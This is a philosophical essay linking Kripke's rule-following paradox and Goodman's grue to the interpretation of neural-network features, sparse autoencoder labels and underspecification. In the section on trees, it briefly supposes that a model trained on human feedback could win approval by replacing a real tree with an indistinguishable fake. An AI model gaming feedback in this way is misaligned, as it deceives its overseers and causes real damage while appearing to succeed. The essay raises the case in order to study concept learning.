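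**Dispositions include mistakes.** Suppose Jones tends to forget to carry. Given 68 + 57, she adds 8 and 7, writes the 5, drops the 1, then adds 6 and 5 and gets 115. We want to say she meant plus and made a mistake. But if the answers she would give determine what she meant, then she meant a function whose value for 68 and 57 is 115, and her answer was right. On this account she could not make a systematic mistake, because any stable habit of answering would count as part of what she means.

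A defender can point to Jones's other dispositions. She would probably notice the slip if she checked her work, and would accept a correction from someone else. Counting these dispositions seems a reasonable way to handle many mistakes. But as Boghossian notes, it doesn't help with inaccessible numbers, since Jones can't check a sum she can't read.

Boghossian adds his own objection. Jones seems to be disposed to say "125" because she means plus by "+". If meaning plus were just that disposition, the disposition would have to explain itself.

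Henry Jackman, another contributor to the collection Verheggen edited, thinks dispositions can meet Kripke's objections if we interpret Jones's whole language together instead of reading each word's meaning off the dispositions tied to it. On his view, the right interpretation is the one that makes the best sense of everything she is disposed to say and do. This allows for error, because an interpretation on which she means plus and sometimes slips may fit the rest of her behaviour better than one on which she never slips. It is harder to see how the view settles which answers are correct for inaccessible numbers, unless the standard for a good interpretation itself favours plus.

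### Ideal conditions

The usual repair is to count only the answers Jones would give under ideal conditions. She must not be tired or distracted, and for very long numbers she must also have enough memory and time. But it is hard to specify these conditions without assuming what she means.

We could describe the ideal conditions in physical terms, for example by saying that Jones has slept well, is sitting in a quiet room, and has as much extra brain matter as the sum requires. But some people forget to carry even when rested and comfortable. And Kripke said that we have no idea what the extra brain matter would do to a person. It might drive her mad, or lead her to answer according to a rule like quus.

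Or we could say that conditions are ideal when Jones carries out her intentions for "+". She will then give the sum if she intends to add, and the "quum" if she intends to quadd. The charge of circularity is that this description picks out plus only if we have already settled that she intends plus.

Boghossian doubts for a different reason that ideal conditions can be part of what it is to mean plus. There could be creatures (his example is Jabba the Hutt, from *Star Wars*) who do arithmetic best in a noisy room with harsh lighting and too little sleep. They could surely mean plus too, but not if meaning plus consists in giving the right answers under conditions that suit human beings.

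In 2020 Jared Warren, who also defended Jackson's reply to grue, proposed a version meant to avoid the circle by stating its conditions without mentioning meaning or intention. On his account, a situation is normal if nothing inside or outside Jones is interfering with her general mental functioning, as drunkenness or exhaustion would. She means plus if she stably gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, so that the ratio of wrong answers to right ones shrinks towards zero as the number of questions increases.

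The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Jones could satisfy the description while meaning some quus-like function and answering wrongly. To exclude all such functions, Warren would have to add that Jones means plus, which would make the account circular after all.

On its own, this reply seems inadequate. Warren can say that meaning plus consists in having the disposition, so nobody could have it and mean something else. The encyclopedia's notes reply to this defence that he still needs a reason to think a description that never mentions meaning would pick out addition and none of its rivals. He has one for numbers that Jones can handle, because addition is the function that her answers fit under normal conditions, but her answers give him no such reason for inaccessible numbers.

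Dispositional accounts therefore do better than Kripke allowed, but still don't provide all he asked for. They can exclude rivals that differ from plus on numbers humans could add, but not rivals that differ only on numbers too large for us. Boghossian accordingly thinks he has shown that if natural facts alone, such as facts about behaviour, brains and surroundings, fix what we mean, then what we mean by "+" is indeterminate. He doesn't think he has shown that nobody means anything.

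He supports this with a further argument. Suppose that answering like an adder on all accessible numbers were enough to make a person mean plus. Someone who means a function that differs from plus only on inaccessible numbers will also answer like an adder on all the accessible ones, so she would mean plus after all. No human being could then mean the other function by a basic, undefined symbol, and Boghossian sees nothing that would explain why plus should be so special. A dispositionalist could perhaps accept that no one can mean such a function by an undefined symbol, since people who think about quus-like functions do so by using a definition, but would still have to explain what favours plus.

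The same difficulty arises outside mathematics. There are only finitely many dogs, but the word "dog" applies to every possible dog and to nothing else. Jones has no settled response to most possible cases.

### Agreement and correction

Kripke then described what he called a sceptical solution. On this view, there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demanded, but ordinary talk about meaning does not need one. We ask when people may say that Jones means plus, and what use it is to them to say so, rather than what would make it true.

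They may say it when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and when her mistakes are the sort people make in adding. The answer 115 is that sort of mistake, but 5 is not. If Jones says 5, other people will correct her, and if she keeps giving such answers, they will stop treating her as meaning plus. The practice is useful because people depend on one another's arithmetic. For example, a customer who asks for five apples needs the grocer to count as she does.

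Correction by others also creates a difference between being right and seeming right. In the solution Kripke described, there is no such difference for a person considered in isolation, because whatever seems right to her counts as right. That is why he took Wittgenstein to have ruled out a private language, one whose rules only a single speaker could follow.

This is easily confused with the view that "+" stands for whatever function most people would compute, which would be a dispositional account applied to the whole community. Paul Horwich defends a view like this. It can explain how Jones goes wrong when everybody else carries the 1. But Blackburn pointed out that a community's dispositions are finite too, and that on this view whatever seems right to the community would be right. Wright (1984) likewise held that the community does no better than the lone speaker when it comes to objective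 meaning.

Kripke set out the sceptical solution on Wittgenstein's behalf without endorsing it. Martin Kusch defends it in a book. George Wilson interprets it more mildly. On his reading, the sceptic has refuted one account of facts about meaning, on which a speaker first picks out a property to serve as the standard for her word, but there may still be more modest facts about meaning.

Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, objects that the solution turns rule-following into an honorific. On that account, when we say that Jones follows the rule for addition, we welcome her as one of us but do not describe anything she is doing.

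The solution may also be incoherent. Deciding when to say "Jones means plus" is itself a practice with a right and a wrong way to go on. Our rule might be to say it of people whose answers agree with ours, or to do that until 2030 and afterwards say it only of people who answer 5. Everything we have done so far fits both rules. If there are no facts about which rule people follow, there is no fact about which of these is ours, and the solution relies on a kind of fact it rules out. Boghossian made an influential objection of this kind in 1989. Defenders can reply that people do agree about how to go on, and that explanation stops there. This is plausible as a description of how we judge other speakers, but it leaves unexplained what makes the shared way of going on correct.

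Pettit tries to keep the social practice without the scepticism. He imagines creatures who resemble us but do not yet follow rules. Training makes them sensitive to certain patterns, as it does with simpler animals. They also act together and teach their young. When two of them disagree about a case, they assume that at least one of them isn't functioning properly, so they come to treat the pattern as something any of them can get wrong. They can then try to track it, and Pettit counts this as following a rule. Miller suspects that the account is circular, because it may assume that the creatures can already follow rules.

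### Meaning as a basic fact

Non-reductionists reject the sceptic's demand for a more basic fact that makes it true that Jones meant plus. They say her meaning plus is itself a fact, which doesn't consist in anything else, such as her dispositions or mental pictures. Colin McGinn complained that the sceptic never justified his assumption that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of another kind.

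Kripke had considered this view briefly. He allowed that it might be irrefutable but called it "desperate", because it leaves the nature of the state mysterious. Jones's mind is finite, and she hasn't thought about each possible sum, yet the state is supposed to settle the right answer to every one. She is also supposed to know that she is in this state without working it out from evidence.

Wright thinks the first of these features is quite ordinary. Suppose a landowner intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land. His intention covers people he has never heard of, on occasions he has never imagined, and nobody finds that mysterious. The example shows that we credit people with open-ended intentions all the time, but it doesn't explain how they manage to have them. The sceptic can ask about "trespass" exactly what he asked about "plus". Wright accepts that our knowledge of our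 own intentions needs explaining, and he proposes that what a person intends depends on her own best judgement about it.

John McDowell locates the mistake earlier, in the assumption that to understand a rule is to interpret it. If every rule needed an interpretation, the interpretation would need one too, and so on without end. McDowell thinks Wittgenstein described this regress to expose the assumption behind it. In the same passage as the paradox, Wittgenstein wrote that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, and that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation. For McDowell, people trained in a shared custom can act on the rule without interpreting it.

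This passage is a large part of the case against Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued in 1984 that Wittgenstein regarded philosophical scepticism as nonsense and would never have built his book around a sceptical problem. According to Verheggen, commentators rejected Kripke's interpretation almost unanimously. Kripke himself had claimed only to present Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. Many philosophers soon set aside the question of whether the argument was Wittgenstein's, because they would have to answer the puzzle either way.

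Non-reductionists give up the hope of explaining meaning in terms of behaviour, brains and surroundings. Anandi Hattiangadi accepts this. She argues that there could be a world physically just like ours whose inhabitants mean quaddition by "+", and that facts about meaning are therefore something over and above the physical facts. Other non-reductionists say more about what meaning requires. Verheggen holds that a person can have a language only if she has communicated with somebody else about things in a world they share, but she does not claim to reduce meaning to this condition.

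If meaning plus is a basic fact, it meets the extensionality condition at once, since meaning plus fixes the extension of plus. But this does not help anyone find out whether Jones means plus or quus. Her neighbours still have to judge by what she says and does, which fits both if plus and quus differ only for numbers too large for her to add.

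## How do the two puzzles apply to a feature inside a neural network?

Jones's neighbours can ask her to do only a limited number of sums. An engineer studying a neural network is better placed, because she can run the network on any input she chooses and measure how strongly each feature activates.

Most recent work on features uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the activity of one layer. It learns a long list of directions, often tens of thousands, and approximates each pattern of activity by combining a small number of them. Each direction is a candidate feature. In the simplest version, a feature's activation is

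$$a = \max(0,\; w\cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of the layer's activations for a given input, $w$ is the direction, and $w\cdot x$ measures how strongly the direction is present. The bias $b$ is a fixed number that sets how strong the direction must be for the feature to activate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a direction alone does not determine which inputs activate the feature. If $w\cdot x$ is 3, a bias of −2 gives an activation of 1, and a bias of −4 gives 0. The direction, the bias and the activation rule together determine whether any given input activates the feature.

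The main difference from Goodman's case is that the engineer can find out today how a feature responds to any text someone might write in 2035, by writing the text herself and running it. Nobody can yet check the colour of an emerald that will be mined in 2035. How the feature would respond to a text also doesn't depend on whether she ever runs it, so Jackson's reply to grue is well supported here. The label "dogs in texts that somebody has run, cats in all other texts" could be true of a feature only by an extraordinary coincidence, since nothing in the weights depends on which texts she picks.

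Rival labels are harder to dismiss when they depend on what a text contains rather than on whether anyone has run it through the network, because the engineer can test any single text but can't test them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ ten-word passages, and a computer that ran a billion of them a second would need about $3\times10^{23}$ years to get through them all.

### Three gaps

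The training data do not determine which function the network will learn, and a sample of a feature's activations does not determine which human description fits the feature. Even a complete record of the feature's activations would not determine which of them, if any, are mistakes.

Goodman's puzzle applies to the gap between training data and function and to the gap between sample and label. In both cases, there is a definite answer that the examples do not reveal, and further tests can reveal more of it. Kripke's puzzle applies to the gap between activation and correctness. An engineer could know how the feature responds to every input and still ask what would make one of those responses wrong.

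### What the training data leave open

Engineers train a network by reducing a numerical measure of its errors, called the loss. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that the loss determines the best possible answer only for inputs that have some chance of appearing in the data. If thermal images of spaniels never appear, the network's answers to them don't affect the loss. Networks also often have more adjustable weights than training examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights can fit the examples perfectly.

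*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites the well-known case of a network that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. If the wolves in a set of pictures stand in snow and the other animals don't, the concepts "wolf" and "snow" fit those pictures equally well. A single picture of a husky in snow distinguishes the two concepts, because only "snow" applies to it.

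Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply quus to the same gap. They treat the training data as a finite history of use, like Jones's past sums, and argue that it cannot establish which rule a model has acquired. They tested addition in models whose training covered numbers only up to a certain length. Accuracy was close to perfect up to that length and collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from earlier research often moved the point of collapse but did not remove it.

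They also apply the sceptic's question to dispositions, asking how anyone could know that a model is disposed to add and not to quadd. For a network, we can partly answer this by giving it longer sums, as they did. So far the problem is Goodman's, because the function exists and the training sums were poor evidence about it. Kripke's question arises when we ask how to describe the collapse. We could say that the model was adding and broke down on long numbers, or that it computed some other function throughout and never made an error. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has the rule to decline gradually as its memory or precision runs out, so they count a sudden collapse as evidence against addition. That seems like reasonable evidence, but Jones's accuracy might also fall suddenly if the numbers no longer fitted on her sheet of paper.

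### How researchers label features

A sparse autoencoder has so many features that researchers usually ask a language model to label them. The one used in the experiments in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 65,536. The paper describes showing a language model ten random phrases that activate a feature and ten random phrases that do not, then asking what the activating phrases have in common. For images, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) took the 25 training pictures that activated each feature most strongly and had GPT-5.5 describe their common theme.

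Suppose ten activating phrases all mention dogs, and the other ten phrases are about taxes, football and the weather. The language model writes "mentions of dogs". But "mentions of dogs or wolves" also fits all twenty phrases, and so does "mentions of dogs, other than guide dogs" if no guide dog appears in the sample.

The sample is much more likely to reveal one of these rivals than the other. If wolves account for 5% of the feature's activations, ten random activating phrases have about a 40% chance of including a wolf. But if the feature doesn't respond to guide dogs, only the ten non-activating phrases could show it. If one non-activating phrase in 100,000 mentions a guide dog, the chance that the sample includes one is about 1 in 10,000.

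Choosing the 25 strongest images creates a different bias. These images show what the feature responds to most strongly, but it may also respond weakly to many other things, which a label based on these images will leave out.

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that the problem affects all the main methods, because each relies on a user to specify or recognise a concept from a few instances. His example is a part of a network that responds to the region of a picture where people see a plane, but may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He suggests combining different kinds of methods, such as one that starts from pictures the user has chosen and one that generates a picture to activate that part of the network as strongly as possible. If the generated picture showed a barred tube without wings, that would be evidence against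 the label "plane". Räz thinks agreement between methods should raise our confidence in a label, though it can't conclusively confirm it.

### How far the labels extend

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether a feature responds to new texts similar to those that activate it. They collected fifteen activating texts for each feature and had a language model write ten more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They did not use labels, so a badly worded label could not cause a low score.

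Most features scored well. But of 1,347 features that had done very well on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were similar, the researchers asked people to judge 62 that had not activated their feature. The judges rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the activating texts, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature. So a feature can seem to stand for a concept and yet miss many clear cases of it. Autoencoders with more features had lower average sensitivity.

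This result is encouraging for most features, but only on texts close to the original sample. The study also left out rare features and those that stopped responding when the researchers shortened the texts. These exclusions may have favoured simpler features.

Zhang and colleagues compared features with concepts across a whole vocabulary. They looked for features that stood for a token's first letter, using the 168,964 tokens (words and pieces of words) in a small language model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters. For each letter, they picked the most selective feature that responded to at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Doing this in 36 autoencoders gave 936 pairs of a feature and a letter.

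The feature matched the letter in only 5% of the pairs, even though a match required only 70% of the tokens activating the feature to begin with the letter. Most often, the feature responded to nearly all the tokens beginning with the letter but also to many others, so its extension was 2.7 times as large as the letter's. The feature for "b", for example, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place, and the researchers concluded that the features stand for something like "the letter near the start".

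This gives "begins with b" a rival that nobody had to invent. The researchers had a language model write a rule for the "b" feature, and an ordinary test did not expose the problem. The rule scored 0.93 out of 1 on tokens held back for testing but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-back sample contained equal numbers from several groups of tokens, so it had too few of the ordinary tokens that an overly broad rule wrongly includes. None of the other simple descriptions they tried fitted the features well either.

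The same model produced a rule for 79% of a random selection of features, but only 26% of the selection had a rule that passed a test on new tokens. However, a poor fit doesn't show that a feature is a jumble. Zhang and colleagues treat every feature's extension as a concept in its own right, and say that a feature looks mixed only relative to the concepts people already have.

### A fish the autoencoder had never seen

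Another of their experiments concerned a concept missing from the autoencoder's training data. They used photographs from ten classes, including the tench, a freshwater fish. An existing image network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on these lists, some with the tench photographs included and some without. They then looked for single features, or combinations of features active together, that picked out tench.

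They scored each candidate on precision (of the pictures that activate it, the share that show a tench) and recall (of the pictures that show a tench, the share that activate it). The F1 score combines the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

| Type of autoencoder | Best F1, trained with tench | Best F1, trained without tench |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the highest-scoring features for each picture | 0.98 | 0.80 |
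| Keeps every feature with a positive score | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Features learned from the other nine classes could therefore together identify many of the tench pictures. The 0.74 in the table came from a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. Nearly all the pictures that activated the combination showed a tench, but 39% of the tench pictures did not activate it. A person who looked at ten random activating pictures would have a more than even chance of seeing only tench, and in that case would have no reason to suspect that the label "tench" was too broad.

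The researchers used labelled tench pictures to choose the combination, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would have found it without knowing what to look for. A simple classifier trained with labels on the image network's own output separated tench from the rest almost perfectly. That output therefore contained the information needed to recognise the missing pictures, but the autoencoder's features captured only part of it.

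### Trees and what people would call trees

Sometimes the labeller can't distinguish cases that the training data also fails to distinguish. The online post *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives the example of a language model that learns the concept "tree" from human writing. People identify trees by looking at them and using what they know, so a good enough fake can fool them. The model might therefore learn a concept that applies to trees, or one that applies to whatever people would call a tree.

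Suppose that one in every 10,000 things people write about as trees is a fake that nobody has noticed. Both concepts apply to the other 9,999, but only the concept that includes people's mistakes applies to the fake. The writer called the fake a tree, and the model is trained to predict what people write, so training favors that concept whenever the two differ in this way. This makes the case worse than grue, where the emeralds observed so far fit both hypotheses equally well.

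An engineer who labels the feature by reading passages that activate it would write "trees" in either case, because she can't pick out a fake that fooled the writer. More passages of the same kind wouldn't help. She could test the feature on a passage in which a character rests under a tree and the narrator explains that stagehands built it from fibreglass. But she can write such tests only for the kinds of deception she has thought of.

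One commenter expected that training with human feedback on real tasks would teach a model which things are actually trees. The post's author replied that the model could also earn approval by cutting down the tree and leaving a papier-mâché copy, if the person giving feedback can't tell the copy from a real tree. Asking the model in plain English for "actual" trees assumes that it already connects the word with the intended concept.

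The author is less sure that "actually a tree" is well defined. It might mean whatever people would conclude after studying as much biology as they liked, but that process may never settle on an answer. The author is optimistic mainly because a model may need the concept of a real tree to make its own predictions about the world. Fake trees don't grow or drop acorns, so distinguishing them from real ones can help a model that has to predict what happens next, and not just what people will say.

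### Mistake or part of the concept?

Karmacharya and colleagues also found that when a picture came from the same source as the training images, the labels of the features it activated tended to fit what it showed. The labels fitted less well when the picture was corrupted or showed an unfamiliar kind of thing.

Suppose that the network that confused wolves with snow has a feature that responds to snow and pushes the output towards "wolf", and that this feature also responds to a white sandy beach. We could say that the feature stands for snow and misfires on the beach, or that it stands for white ground and responds correctly. A record of its response to every possible picture would not show which description is right, because it would list the activations without marking any of them as errors. Jones's habit of forgetting to carry raised the same difficulty.

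*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), in line with most philosophers who write about representation, holds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. If a feature stood for whatever activates it, it could never misfire, and calling it a representation of snow would add nothing to the list of inputs that activate it. Philosophers have therefore looked beyond a feature's activations to its causes, its use and its history for something that could fix what it represents.

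**Causes.** On the simplest account, a neuron's activation represents whatever causes it. *What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) describes this account in order to reject it. White sand caused the activation, so on this account the feature represents snow or white sand, and there was no mistake. It is also unclear which cause counts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites Jerry Fodor's point that a dog affects a perceiver through a chain of causes, including the light it reflects and the image on the retina, and that the perceiver's state might represent any link in the chain. For a network, the candidates would include the snow, the light reaching the camera and the pattern of pixels. A common repair is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, but this requires explaining why a beach is not a normal condition. The appeal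 to ideal conditions for Jones had much the same problem.

Other accounts look at how the rest of the system uses the activation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires a representation to play a causal part in producing behaviour that concerns the thing represented. A printed map carries information about which inks the factory had in stock, but a walker who navigates by it doesn't use that information, so for her the map doesn't represent the ink. Freiesleben likewise requires more than a matching pattern of activation. Removing or altering the unit must also change how the network performs tasks that involve the concept. He finds that single neurons often match their supposed concepts only weakly and also fail this second test.

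The way a network uses a feature can rule out many labels for it, but it is harder to tell from use when the feature misfires. The feature pushes the output towards "wolf" in the same way whether the ground is snow or sand, so its use does not show which of the two is the mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers a way to identify errors from use. In its example, a network almost perfectly carries out a simple procedure in which one step records whether two shapes are the same. For one pair of different shapes, the corresponding state inside the network is the one it has for matching shapes, and the network gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that the state misrepresents the shapes as the same, and this helps explain the wrong answer. But a more complicated procedure, with an exception for that pair, would describe the network perfectly,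 and the state would then be correct. We can therefore call the state an error only if we have a reason to prefer the simpler procedure.

According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of responding to, and it gets that function from its history. Karen Neander, for instance, held that toads evolved a perceptual state whose function is to respond to small, dark, moving things. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the idea to language models, with training in place of evolution. The weights get their functions from how they helped to reduce the loss. On this view, the feature's response to the beach can be a real misfire, because the training pictures contained no beaches and so responding to beaches played no part in how the feature came about.

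This account handles error better than the other two, but it makes the correctness of an activation depend on the training data, which fit more than one concept. All the white ground in the training pictures was snow, so responding to snow and responding to white ground reduced the loss by the same amount. The training history is also compatible with the feature's function being to detect wolves, since the feature reduced the loss only because wolves tended to be where the snow was. Its response to a husky in snow would then be a misfire, though the same response is correct if the function was to detect snow.

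Relying on history also has an odd implication for Swampman, an imaginary exact physical copy of a person who comes into existence by chance. According to classical teleosemantics, his states represent nothing because they have no history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports that Nicholas Shea, who defends a theory of this type, accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first. On such a theory, two networks with identical weights but different training data could have features that respond identically but represent different things. An engineer could not work out from the weights alone which activations were errors.

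A researcher may not need to settle what a feature represents. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes an attitude, borrowed from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, on which researchers use features to predict and control a network without claiming that they are its real concepts. If the label "snow" predicts a feature's activations well enough for her purpose, she can record a beach that also activates it as an exception. This works as long as she only wants to know what the network will do. If she explains an output by saying that the network mistook sand for snow, she is relying on a claim about what the feature represents.

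### Proxies for concepts

Boge (2024) proposes in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that networks have stand-ins for concepts rather than concepts. A functional concept proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept within some set of tasks, but not in every task outside it. The snow feature could serve as a proxy for "wolf" when the task is to sort pictures like those in the training set, but not when the pictures include a husky in snow.

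Boge uses a modest notion of a concept that does not require language. A concept, for him, is a fairly stable mental representation that a person or animal can revise and combine with others, and that helps explain the person's or animal's successes. For example, a student who first hears of epigenetics may know only that it sounds like genetics, and later connect it with proteins, diabetes and much else. Boge doubts that networks trained to reduce a single loss can enrich their representations in this way. He thinks their mistakes on altered tasks show that the links to other concepts are missing or wrong, though he allows that it may be right to credit future systems with concepts.

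His definition is deliberately broad. When a referee asked whether an automatic door with an electric eye would have a proxy for "person", he answered that it presumably would, because its designers built it that way. He finds deep networks special because they develop proxies by themselves. Some of these proxies may let a network succeed at tasks where no human concept would help, and engineers may then have no existing label for them.

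The idea suggests a better way to write labels. An engineer can label a feature "a proxy for 'dog' on daylight photographs", which limits the claimed match to those photographs and leaves open whether it holds on thermal images. She can then report that a strange activation falls outside the range where the match holds, without deciding whether it is a mistake. But she still has to generalise from the inputs she has tested to decide where that range ends.

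Quus is a good proxy for addition on numbers below 57. Jones's dispositions also match addition only for numbers short enough for her to read. If something is a mere proxy whenever it fails to match a concept outside some range, the sceptic can ask why Jones has the concept of addition rather than a proxy with a wider range. Boge avoids this question by assuming that people have concepts, and says in a footnote that he is setting aside Wittgenstein's doubts about meaning.

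## Can more training examples settle which concept is learned?

Quus fits Jones's past answers only because she had never added a number as large as 57. If a teacher had once shown her that 68 + 57 is 125, the sceptic would have needed a different function. More examples do eliminate rivals, and we can calculate how many are needed to eliminate a particular one from how often it disagrees with the intended concept on inputs drawn from the same source as the examples.

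### How many examples it takes

Suppose a teacher picks inputs at random and labels each one correctly. Let ε be the share of such inputs that the rival would label differently. One example fails to expose the rival with probability 1 − ε. If the teacher picks n inputs independently, the probability that none of them exposes it is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

The right-hand side falls to 5% when n reaches ln(20)/ε, which is about 3/ε. So 300 examples give at least a 95% chance of exposing a rival that is wrong on one input in 100. If the rival is wrong on one input in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 examples.

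A single example can rule out many rival concepts at once, so the number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of rivals. If each of N rivals is wrong about at least a fraction ε of inputs, ln(20N)/ε examples are enough for a 95% chance of ruling them all out. With a million rivals and an ε of 1 in 10,000, that is about 168,000 examples, less than six times as many as for one rival.

The formula helps only a learner who considers a limited range of concepts, so it does not conflict with the counting argument about the tiles, in which the surviving concepts always split evenly over every unlabelled case. For the pictures made of 25 black or white squares, there are so many possible concepts that the formula requires more than 200 billion examples, though there are fewer than 34 million pictures.

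The value of ε also depends on where the examples come from. If a teacher picks sums at random using the numbers from 0 to 99, plus and quus give different answers on about two thirds of them, so three sums have a 97% chance of including at least one that distinguishes the two. If she uses only numbers below 57, ε is zero and no number of sums will distinguish them. For the same reason, no number of emeralds examined before t can distinguish green from grue.

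Choosing examples deliberately can be much more efficient than picking them at random. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, describe a set of pictures labelled "kitchen" that would also fit "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". One picture of an outdoor kitchen rules out "indoors". But a teacher will include that picture on purpose only if she has thought of the rival, or at least of the ways kitchens vary.

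Even when the training data contain an example that rules out a rival concept, a network may not learn from it. Training reduces the average loss, and one example in 30,000 contributes little to that average. The network might also treat the example as an exception and go on handling similar inputs as before.

### Learning in the limit

In 1967 the computer scientist Mark Gold considered what a learner could achieve if the examples never ran out. In his method, as Achille and Soatto describe it, the learner lists all the concepts it is considering and, after each example, guesses the first one that fits every example so far. If the right concept is on the list, only finitely many wrong ones come before it. Each of those is wrong about some input, so all of them will be eliminated if every input eventually appears. From then on the learner always guesses the right concept. This is called learning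 in the limit, and Gold proved that no other method is uniformly faster.

In the case of addition, let quus-k be the function that works like quus but has k in place of 57. Suppose the learner's list runs from quus-1 to quus-999, then has plus, then continues with quus-1000. After seeing sums with numbers up to 56, the learner guesses quus-57. When it sees that 68 + 57 is 125, it changes its guess to quus-69. Once it has seen a correct sum that includes 999 or a larger number, it guesses plus, and if the teacher means plus, it never changes its guess again.

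But if the teacher means quus-5000, the learner will also reach plus and keep guessing it until a sum includes a number of 5,000 or more. Until then its experience is the same with both teachers, so a learner can have found the right concept for good without being able to know that it has. Achille and Soatto conclude that an outside observer can't generally establish in finite time that a network has captured a concept, and so has to keep testing it.

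Gold's guarantee doesn't help with grue. A learner who puts "all emeralds are grue" ahead of "all emeralds are green" will predict that emeralds first observed after t will be blue, then see a green one soon after t and correct itself. That counts as success by Gold's standard, but the miner wants to know before t what to expect afterwards. The guarantee also requires every input to turn up eventually. An engineer who trains a network only on daylight photographs will never meet this condition, however long she continues.

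A learner can settle a claim such as "all emeralds are green" with at most one change of mind, by accepting it until a counterexample appears. Barman and colleagues also object that this method assumes "green" keeps the same meaning as the examples come in, which Kripke's sceptic disputes. The objection is about meaning, so it doesn't affect an engineer who only wants to know which function a network computes.

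A network can't learn a concept it can't represent, however many examples it is given. Achille and Soatto show that a standard feed-forward network, in which information passes once through a fixed series of layers, can't represent the concept of an even number. Such a network can divide the number line into only finitely many regions, but odd and even numbers alternate forever. They argue that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, could in principle represent any concept a computer can compute, but that existing training methods can't make them do so.

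### When every example is an instance

The teacher in the calculation picked inputs first and then labelled them. People often learn words mostly from positive examples instead. An adult points to dogs and says "dog", but rarely points to a lamp post and says "not a dog". If the examples are random members of the concept, they carry information about how large the concept is.

Suppose one concept has 10 members and another has 100, including those same 10. Three examples, each picked at random from the members of the teacher's concept, all belong to the smaller one. If the teacher had the smaller concept in mind, each particular example had a probability of 1/10, and if she had the larger one in mind, 1/100. The examples therefore multiply the odds in favour of the smaller concept by

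$$\left(\frac{1/10}{1/100}\right)^3 = 1{,}000$$

Even a learner who initially favoured the larger concept by 100 to 1 would now favour the smaller by 10 to 1. Psychologists call this the size principle. It explains why a child who hears "dax" applied to three Dalmatians, and to no other dogs, might reasonably suspect that the word means Dalmatians. If it meant dogs in general, it would be a coincidence that all three were Dalmatians.

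The effect depends on how the teacher chose the examples. If she had picked three things without regard to the concept and then labelled them, all three would have been labelled "yes" under either concept, so the odds between them would not have changed.

The size principle can't distinguish green from grue, because neither contains the other. Every example found before t is equally probable under both hypotheses. Plus and quus don't differ in size either, since each gives one answer for every pair of numbers.

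The principle can even favour an unwanted rival. "Green and observed before t" is a smaller concept than "green", and every example so far belongs to it. The smallest such concept contains only the three examples. Each example has a probability of 1/3 under this concept, so the three together are about 37 times as likely as under the ten-member concept. Only the prior stops the learner from concluding that a word applies just to the things people have already pointed at.

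### Identical training, different results

Researchers can observe what a set of examples leaves open by training the same network on it many times. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

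On new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies agreed on about 93% of the labels. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other sentence. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, the copies' scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

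*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups of copies, one that made some use of sentence structure and one that treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. Machine-learning researchers now call this kind of problem underspecification, a name D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

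Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to sort strings of brackets into two classes. Two rules fitted all the training strings. Under the counting rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires the brackets to pair up properly, as in "(())". The researchers left out of the training data all strings on which the rules disagree, such as "())(".

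Each transformer saw a million training examples, including repeats, and learned to label new strings of the same kind with at least 99% accuracy. On strings of a different kind, 66 transformers always followed the counting rule, and another 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the data, could shift how often a transformer followed the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points.

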